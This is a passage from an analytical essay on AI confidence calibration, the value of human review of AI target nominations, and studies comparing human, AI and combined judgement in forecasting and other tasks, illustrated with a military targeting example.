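The threshold applies to the probability that a building is military, which may differ from the system's confidence score. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its judgments turn out to be true. For example, about 90 in every 100 buildings that a well-calibrated system marks "90 percent" are military.

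Suppose only 80 of the 100 are valid targets. With C = 9 and B = 1, a commander is right to set her threshold at 90 percent, but she strikes all 100 because the machine's estimate is too high. Her 20 wrong strikes do 180 units of harm, more than twice the 80 units that would have resulted from striking none.

Language models have tended to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence in their answers and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern long known in people. Newer models may do better, and developers can reduce the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes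 a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a training method for the same problem, notes that confidence estimates can become unreliable when the task or subject changes. A change in the base rate is enough to make them wrong. If developers calibrated the building detector where half the buildings were military, it would be correct to report 95 percent confidence that a flagged building there was military. In the town across the river, the correct confidence for the same flag is 16 percent.

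*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains for military readers why a model can give wrong answers with such high confidence. Training a model resembles fitting a curve through a set of points. The curve follows the points closely where there are many, but nothing constrains it where there are none, and the model still produces an answer there. Most models also stop learning once they are in use, so they will not adapt to a new enemy trick until someone retrains them. Small error rates also add up over repeated use. If a system is 95 percent accurate on each image and an inspection takes 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 78.5 percent, provided the errors are independent.

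A staff can check calibration by grouping past scores and comparing each group with what turned out to be true. This is hard in war, because nobody investigates most of the buildings left alone. Calibration alone is also not enough. Software that gave all 10,000 buildings a score of 1 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the staff tell one building from another.

A confidence score also doesn't account for stale data, because the software estimates what a building is from the data it receives. Given a three-year-old photograph of a barracks, it may label the building a barracks with 99 percent confidence and be right about what the photograph shows. If 15 percent of such sites have changed use since then, the chance that this one is still a barracks is about 0.99 × 0.85, or 84 percent, which is below the commander's threshold. Outdated imagery may have contributed in this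 way to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An article on the ICRC law and policy blog makes the related point that AI adds uncertainty about where data came from. The commander needs to see the date and source of the data next to the score, because even better software cannot tell from an old photograph whether a site has since changed use.

### What a human check is worth

Now suppose the software nominates 1,000 buildings over several weeks and 900 of them are military. An analyst reviews them all and rejects 40 of the 100 wrong nominations, but also 60 of the 900 right ones. He makes 880 correct decisions (840 approvals and 40 rejections), whereas approving every nomination would have produced 900. His review therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

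The analyst's review lowered accuracy but cut the total loss by a third. With C = 9 and B = 1, striking everything the software nominated would have produced a loss of 100 × 9 = 900. After the review, 60 wrong strikes added 540 and 60 missed targets added 60, for a total of 600. Evaluators who counted only correct decisions would have recommended removing the analyst.

Each correct rejection saves C and each mistaken one costs B, so the review reduces the loss when:

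share of rejections that are correct > B / (B + C)

If a wrong strike and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the analyst's rejections do more good than harm only if more than half are correct. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, more than 10 percent must be correct. He is right in 40 of his 100 rejections, so they are worthwhile only in the second case.

This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer wrong nominations to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. Let q be the share of nominations that are right, d the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of right ones that he rejects. Review then helps when:

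d / f > [q / (1 − q)] × (B / C)

The analyst rejects 40 percent of the wrong nominations and about 6.7 percent of the right ones, so d / f is 6. When the software is right 90 percent of the time, he needs a ratio above 1. When it is right 99 percent of the time, he needs one above 11. If his habits stay the same, the results per 1,000 nominations are:

| Right nominations | Correct decisions after review | Loss without review | Loss with review |
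|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 880 | 900 | 600 |
| 950 | 907 | 450 | 333 |
| 980 | 923 | 180 | 173 |
| 990 | 928 | 90 | 120 |

His review stops being worthwhile when the software is right slightly more than 98 percent of the time. In practice his habits would probably change. As he came to trust the software, he might reject fewer good nominations but also check less carefully, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

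Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this time in a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. If an error causes a loss L, a review costs c, and a share r of reviewed items is still wrong afterwards, review is worthwhile only when the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. If r is 3 percent and c is 2 percent of L, for example, the threshold is 95 percent.

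*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses an environmental example to show that when time is short, it is best to review the cases with the largest expected saving. The commander with forty targets and one hour could spend six minutes on each of the ten most doubtful instead of ninety seconds on each of the forty. But she would choose those ten by the software's scores, so its most confident mistakes would go unexamined. Also reviewing a few targets picked at random would catch some of them.

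The law may not let her skip the other thirty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. Wolf interprets "feasible" as weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, which nobody can do without first measuring the error rate. Halving the errors prevents 100 wrong nominations in 1,000 if 20% are wrong, but only 5 if 1% are. A person's approval also makes someone answerable for the strike, which none of these formulas accounts for.

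### Better than whom?

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either alone.

Augmentation is easier to achieve than synergy. When the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation simply by following its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a person is involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

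Whether the pair achieves synergy can depend on the scoring. Suppose the analyst alone would judge 800 of the 1,000 buildings correctly. Getting 880 right with the software is augmentation, because it beats his own 800, but not synergy, because the software alone gets 900. Scored by loss, the pair's 600 is lower than the software's 900. It is also lower than the analyst's own loss, making the result synergy, if more than 50 of his 200 mistakes would have been wrong strikes.

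Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when synergy in accuracy is possible. If the machine is more accurate than the person and the final decision follows them whenever they agree, synergy requires the person to be right in more than half of the cases where he overrides the machine. This is the same as the analyst's condition when all errors are equally serious.

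In seven clinical studies, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and decided again. In three of them, the doctors and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. In a study of knee scans, the doctors alone were right 76 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent and the two together 77 percent. When the doctors kept to their own view against the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. In a study of bowel endoscopy, the doctors were more accurate than the AI, and when they kept to their own view against it, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. The two together were more accurate than either alone.

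Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four studies without synergy, doctors seldom abandoned a correct diagnosis because of bad advice, but usually rejected good advice when their diagnosis was wrong. That looks more like algorithm aversion than excessive trust. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice may have made the doctors reluctant to change it. The researchers instead blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

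Synergy is also of limited use to a commander. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can measure it until the truth is known, so she cannot use it to choose whom to believe when she has to decide. It is also relative, so a pair that is right 40 percent of the time has synergy if neither partner alone is right more than 35 percent of the time. And it does not account for how large the gain is or how much time and effort it took.

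### When both make the same mistake

A reviewer can correct a machine only if he is sometimes right when it is wrong. If a better analyst uses his own information to catch 90 of the 100 wrong nominations, but still rejects 60 good targets, the loss falls from 900 to 150. But if 80 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database of military sites, and he checks the nominations against the same database, he misses all 80. He catches 18 of the other 20 and still rejects 60 good targets, so the loss is 798. The review achieves very little, even though the analyst is as skilled and careful as before.

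In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image classifiers identify everyday objects in distorted photographs, then combined the answers of two people, two machines, or one of each. The correlation between partners' judgements was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines, but only about 0.4 for a person and a machine. Mixed pairs could therefore beat the others, sometimes even when one partner was noticeably weaker. The gap in accuracy between the partners could not be large, though, and the higher their correlation, the smaller it had to be. Steyvers and colleagues call the mixed pairs' advantage over the other pairs "complementarity", which is a different comparison from synergy.

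A statistical model combined these answers, so the experiment does not show that an officer would combine them equally well. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) similarly conclude from theory that combining two partners' answers and confidence gains little when the partners tend to fail on the same cases. They exclude discussion, which might lead the partners to an answer that neither had at first.

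The people and machines in the photograph experiment made different mistakes on the same pictures because they process images differently. This difference helps when a picture is blurred, but not when it is three years old, because both will correctly identify a building that has since changed use. Targeting is especially exposed to this problem because, as *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) observes, a leader's certainty about a target almost always rests on intelligence analysis.

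Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the machine's data and asks whether the result seems right, from a check that applies information the machine has not used. According to the disputed account of Lavender, the reviewer checked only that the target was male. That was new information, but it could not show that a man was a civilian. A recent drone flight or a call to someone who knows the street would take longer but catch more errors.

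Shared sources also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A flag from the building detector raised the probability from 1 to 16 percent. If a second detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, flags the same building, the odds rise by another factor of 19 and the probability reaches about 78 percent. If the second detector repeats the first one's data, the probability is still 16 percent. The commander sees two flags in both cases, so she has to ask where each came from.

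## Tests of how well officials and AI models judge probability

When a commander asks how likely it is that a flagged building is a command post, the answer often comes from an intelligence officer, so how well her threshold for striking works depends on how well he judges probability. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested this skill in 1,894 national security officials, who made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023.

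The officials were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, Norway's Defence Intelligence School and the Canadian Forces College. Nearly three-quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at such a school, so the sample resembles the people who run headquarters or advise those who do. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part.

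Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and officials were told not to look up the answers. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

### Ninety percent sure, right 57 percent of the time

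When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Statements they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. When they were certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and soldiers did no better or worse than civilians.

Friedman compares the officials with two other groups. One was 775 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks, who took the same survey as one National War College class. The other was participants in the Good Judgment Project, a study that recruited thousands of people to forecast international politics. They answered different questions from the officials.

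| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Suppose one of these officials advises the commander on the river, who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed target and therefore requires a probability above 90 percent. He rates 100 buildings just above 90 percent, and she strikes them all. If his "90 percent" corresponds to a true probability of 57 percent, 43 of the buildings are civilian. Counting a missed target as a loss of 1, her loss is 43 × 9 = 387, compared with 57 if she had struck none. A true probability of 57 percent would justify a strike only if she considered a wrong strike less than about a third worse than a missed target. Requiring 95 percent from him would hardly help, because claims made at that level were true only 62 percent of the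 time.

An intelligence officer may well be better at judging buildings than defence budgets, so 57 percent is not an estimate of targeting errors. But neither he nor the commander can know how much better until someone compares his past estimates with what turned out to be true. Friedman reports that the idea of such feedback was new to every class.

### How the Brier score works

Friedman measured each official's accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. An official who gives 75 percent to a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If the statement is false, the score is 0.75² = 0.5625. Lower scores are better, and the squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.250, regardless of which statements are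 true.

The officials' average score was 0.280. Sixty-eight percent of them did worse than 0.250, so they would have scored better by declaring complete ignorance on every question. Sixteen percent did worse than they could have expected to do by picking probabilities at random.

They did know something, though. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often. Overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge, and the statements rated at 90 percent show how. Their expected score is:

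0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354

If the officials had said 57 percent instead, their expected score would have been 0.245, slightly better than the score for knowing nothing. The difference of 0.109 is the square of the 33-point gap between their stated confidence and how often they were right. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

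An adviser like this can still help a commander decide which of forty buildings to examine first, because that requires only a sensible ranking. He is much less useful for deciding whether a particular building passes a threshold.

### Statements that seem too likely to be true

The officials were also off by 33 percentage points when they said 90 percent but by 22 when they said 10 percent, which suggests that they believed false statements too easily. To test whether the wording of the questions caused this, Friedman gave half the officials one version of a question and the other half the opposite version. For example, one half might be asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such questions,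 the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

Friedman suggests that people imagine how a statement could be true more readily than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. Either way, a commander who asks "Is this a command post?" will tend to get a probability that is too high. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concentrated on the chance that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Asking for the probabilities of several explanations at once is safer. If the building could be a command post, a clinic or empty, the three probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so raising one means lowering another.

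Officers often express probability in words rather than numbers. In four rounds of the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials answered on a scale that the US National Intelligence Council then recommended, which ran from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certainly". Statements they called almost certain were true 68 percent of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. So the overconfidence did not come from making people use unfamiliar percentages. Words also make overconfidence harder to detect, because nobody can say exactly how often an "almost certain" statement should be true, or whether it passes a 90 percent threshold.

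### Two minutes of reading

Friedman also tested a quick remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a text explaining that earlier classes had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certain answers. The text included a graph of the earlier results and took two minutes to read on average. This group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for a control group of 643 officials who did not read it.

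The improvement equals about a quarter of the standard deviation in the control group's scores and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Friedman attributes 91 percent of it to caution. The readers' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 points in the control group. The text led readers to rely less on what they thought they knew, without teaching them anything about NATO's budgets.

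Even so, the trained officials still did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Each official took only one survey, straight after the reading, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone was still more careful a week later. Friedman accepts that some training methods of this kind may only prime people for the task in front of them.

The usual method, calibration training, takes longer. People estimate probabilities, find out how often they were right, and try again. Friedman cites two studies of longer courses. In the Good Judgment Project, a randomly chosen group took a one-hour online course on reducing cognitive biases and then forecast significantly better than the others. Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that a course of six videos significantly improved the accuracy of intelligence analysts' judgements.

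A general warning to be less certain would do harm in an office that is already too cautious. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. If events that these analysts rate at 80 percent happen 90 percent of the time, for example, Friedman's text would lead them to lower estimates that are already too low. A headquarters therefore has to measure whether its own staff are overconfident or underconfident before it tries to correct them.

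### Quick answers and considered ones

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that a Canadian intelligence organisation produced as part of its work, whereas Friedman studied judgments that individuals wrote down in a few seconds or minutes with nothing at stake. He suggests that an office's working practices may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. The Canadian analysts also specialised in the region they wrote about, so expertise could explain part of the difference in results. Smaller studies of real intelligence work have had mixed results. Nicholas Miller found that American estimates about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time, while Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found both overconfidence and underconfidence in 99 forecasts by US analysts.

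Friedman's survey therefore measures officials' first impressions and cannot give an error rate for considered decisions. He argues that first impressions matter because they anchor later analysis, and because people under stress and short of time have little else to go on. A commander with ninety seconds for each target is in much the same position as his respondents, but the survey is a poor guide to how a staff with three days to study an enemy division will do, because that staff is closer to the Canadian analysts. Respondents were even more overconfident in their 2,546 forecasts than in their answers about present facts, although the forecasting questions may simply have been harder.

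### AI forecasters against the best people

Software might estimate probabilities for the commander better than her officers can. The best evidence comes from tournaments in which AI systems and human experts forecast the same public events before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a contest in early 2026 between ten professional forecasters and the ten best of 173 bots. These bots are programs that typically search the news, reason about the question with one or more language models and submit a probability. The two teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects such as elections, petrol prices and company announcements. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

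For an event that happened, the bot team's score was 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the bots said 60 percent and the professionals 66, the bots scored −9.5. Zero means equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season since the contests began:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
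| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the spring contest the professionals were closer on 64 percent of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

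Other contests give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom the Good Judgment Project identified. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

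The ForecastBench result is weaker than it sounds because its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that forecasters receive the current market price for the half of the benchmark's questions that come from prediction markets. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, clearly beat that price, and 442 did worse. Forecasters may therefore need to do little more than repeat the market price to score well on those questions. The Metaculus contests avoid the extrapolation problem because people and bots answer the same new questions in the same weeks.

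Accuracy scores combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the evidence on calibration alone comes from older systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-4o, on 568 questions. When a model gave a chance of about 50 percent, the event usually happened less often than that, which resembles the officials' readiness to believe false statements. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that another system's forecasts were too close to 50 percent and became more accurate when the researchers moved them further away. The best correction multiplied the logarithm of the odds by 2.27, which turns a forecast of 70 percent into 87 percent.

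Developers therefore need to check which way a system errs, just as a headquarters needs to check its officers. Software is then easier to correct than officers, because one formula applies to every later forecast, while officers have to remember a briefing. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research, reports that such a correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. In Friedman's study, two minutes of reading improved the officials' scores by 0.017.

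The officials' score of 0.280 isn't directly comparable with a bot's, because the officials answered from memory while the bots searched the news and answered different questions. The tournament questions also concern events that newspapers cover and whose outcomes can be checked afterwards. Asking whether an enemy brigade is hiding in a forest is different because the people who know the answer are trying to conceal it.

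### Whether combining forecasts helps

A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if its disagreements tend to point towards the truth. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out how far to move. Let g be the forecast a staff already has and f the model's. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), so λ = 0 ignores the model and λ = 1 adopts its number. Now take past cases, and let d = f − g be the disagreement and e the error in the existing forecast (g minus 1 if the event happened, or g minus 0 if it did not). The Brier score is lowest when:

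λ = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

Suppose that whenever the model is 20 points below the analysts, the analysts are 5 points too high on average. Then λ = (0.20 × 0.05) / 0.20² = 0.25, and the staff should move the analysts' estimate a quarter of the way towards the model's. If the analysts' errors are unrelated to the disagreement, λ is zero and the staff should disregard the model.

Tiwari and colleagues combined language models' forecasts with existing ones from a market, a crowd or a statistical method on 4,974 settled questions. The best of the four models alone had a Brier score about 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts, but the combination improved on their score by 3.35 percent, from about 0.076 to 0.073. The models contributed more where few people had taken part in the market or crowd. The method might therefore help a small intelligence staff, but nobody has tested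 it on one.

The gain roughly halved when the model was given the other forecast before making its own. A headquarters that wants a second opinion from software should therefore record both estimates before sharing either one.

Combining human and model predictions does not always improve accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in predicting which business ventures would succeed. None of the human-model pairings examined, including the best human expert with the best model, did better than the model alone.

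These studies used a formula to combine finished forecasts, whereas an officer will usually consult the software while making up his mind. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, raised forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. This result shows augmentation, but not whether the people improved on what a good model would have forecast alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which people improved even with an assistant prompted to be overconfident. Having to discuss the question may have helped, but the study did not isolate the cause.

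The way people use the software may matter a good deal. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot in which people forecast live market questions, some with AI and some without. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Group | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
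| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The four models alone averaged 0.055. The nine people who checked a prior guess did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time, and their approach is close to what many people imagine a human in the loop doing. But nine is a very small group, they worked in teams of three and so influenced one another, and Ming classified them afterward. People who reason well may also be the ones who choose to argue with the software. Ming is preparing a larger trial that will assign styles of work where possible, which is necessary to find out whether an officer could learn the successful one.

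### Forecasts that depend on what the commander does

A commander seldom needs only the probability that the enemy will cross tonight. She also needs to know how destroying the bridging equipment or moving her reserve would affect it. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision-makers in general can do little with the probability of one outcome unless they also know why it is likely and what would change it.

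AI systems have not yet shown that they are as good at these conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

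A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a commander. Suppose commanders in past battles sent their reserves to a crossing point when they already expected an attack there. Attacks would then often follow reserve movements in the records, and a forecaster could truthfully tell her that an attack is more likely if she moves her reserve there, even if the move would not cause one. To tell whether it would, she would need to know what would have happened if the same commanders, on the same nights, had kept their reserves where they were.

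A war can't be replayed with one decision changed, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what effect it had. They can then check whether an AI forecaster predicted that effect. A good result would not show that the forecaster could do the same in a real operation, such as crossing a river defended by an enemy.

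## Controlled experiments on whether people and AI judge better together

A direct test of whether a commander and her software judge better together needs three results on questions with known answers: hers alone, the software's alone, and the two combined. Few experiments measure all three. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did clearly better on average than people alone, an effect called augmentation. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also include AI working alone. In those, the pair did worse on average than whichever partner was better alone, so there was no synergy on average.

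### How large the gains and losses are

The 420 papers measure different things, such as the quality of an essay or the minutes needed to finish a program. Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread:

g = (average of first group − average of second group) / standard deviation × [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)]

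N is the total number of people in the two groups. The last term corrects for small experiments, which otherwise exaggerate differences, and is close to 1 when N is large.

The average was g = 0.53 for people with AI against people alone, and g = −0.35 for the pair against the better partner. Suppose analysts working alone score 70 out of 100 on average in a test of identifying vehicles, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that analysts with software average 75.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average analyst with software then does better than about 70 percent of those without it. If the software alone averages 78.8, the pair is 3.5 points behind it, which is a g of −0.35. (The scores are invented, and the two published averages come from different sets of comparisons, so a typical experiment need not look like this.)

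Converting results to a common scale lets researchers pool them, but it also treats half a standard deviation of speed as equal to half a standard deviation of accuracy, which a commander would not do. The analyst whose review prevented forty wrong strikes would also count as a failure on a simple accuracy score.

The negative result holds without the 8 of the 54 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues identified as outliers. The average of the rest was −0.20, still clearly below zero. The positive result may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results stay unpublished. Results also varied widely around both averages, and more than 90 percent of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a single headquarters.

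The standard that the pair failed to reach is also demanding, because the experimenter identifies the better partner after seeing the scores. When the two scores are close, the higher one partly reflects luck.

AI agents did nearly all of this analysis. They searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and repeat the process as new research appears. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

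### Which partner is stronger

An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reached a similar result with older technology. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
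| Comparisons with the better partner | 370 | 171 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 2024 analysis mostly pools experiments with simple classifiers, so its averages may not describe work with current AI. The 2026 analysis partly addresses this problem because it covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the earlier one. It still lags behind the newest models, since experiments take time to run and publish.

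In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team used the same kind of interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

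Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about it. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. A person who overrules a more accurate AI must be right in more than half of those cases for the pair to outperform it.

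The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's results most when it was better than they were, but the older analysis found that in those cases the pair did worse than the AI alone. A commander may therefore see her staff do much better with the software and never find out that the software would have done better without them. As models improve, more military tasks will probably come to resemble the hotel review task.

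### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers. The alternative is to give each the part of the task it does better. On the river, software might count the vehicles and identify their types while an intelligence officer judges what the enemy intends to do with them.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI showed larger gains over people alone, and better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and their average effect of 0.22 was not distinguishable from zero.

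These links do not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Researchers probably divide the work when a task splits easily, and such tasks may suit a human-AI pair anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. They call these findings exploratory and ask for experiments that randomly assign ways of working. If a feature made no difference, a test of it would still have about a 3 in 100 chance of producing a result at least as strong as the one linking divided work to synergy (p = 0.031).

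People recruited from online marketplaces for paid tasks gained less from AI than other participants did. Officers might therefore gain more than an average that includes these workers suggests, but the analysis cannot show whether skill, motivation or the choice of task explains the difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. The results may differ because an explanation helps only people who can find out whether it was good.

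### Finding out who was right

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people saw about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback, which means showing participants the right answer after each case.

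Berger and colleagues then compared the pair with the better partner, as before:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Of these four averages, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The 0.30 is based on only 24 comparisons. The difference between the two columns is more convincing for experiments with explanations than for all experiments together. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have been unusual in other ways. However, the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time.

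The pattern makes sense. Suppose the software explains that it identified a vehicle as a missile launcher because of its length and eight wheels. An analyst who later learns which vehicles were launchers can discover that the software mistakes crane trucks for them. Without that information, the explanation only makes the software more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong.

For three studies, Berger and colleagues could track participants from case to case. Participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had information that showed how good it was.

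Feedback in war is often missing or unreliable, so an officer could use targeting software for a year and have less chance to learn its faults than a student gets in an afternoon of exercises with known answers.

### A case in which the pair won

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a game about managing stock. In each period, a player decides how much of one product to order. Orders arrive after a delay, and some never arrive. Unsold goods cost money to store, and sales are lost when the product is out of stock.

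In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each played three games based on real sales data, working in a different way in each. In one, the player received a recommendation from a standard ordering formula and made the decision. In another, the recommendation came from a language model that had seen the formula's answer and explained its own. In the third, the model placed the orders itself, and the player could give it guidance every four periods. The researchers randomly assigned the games to the ways of working and also ran the formula and the model without people.

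| Who made the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Player, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model alone, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Model, with guidance from the player | 0.464 |
| Player, advised by the model | 0.534 |

The score is a standardised measure of profit. Players advised by the model scored about 11 percent higher than the model alone, which was the best performer without such a partnership. (Nobody played without any help, so the person's own score includes the formula's.)

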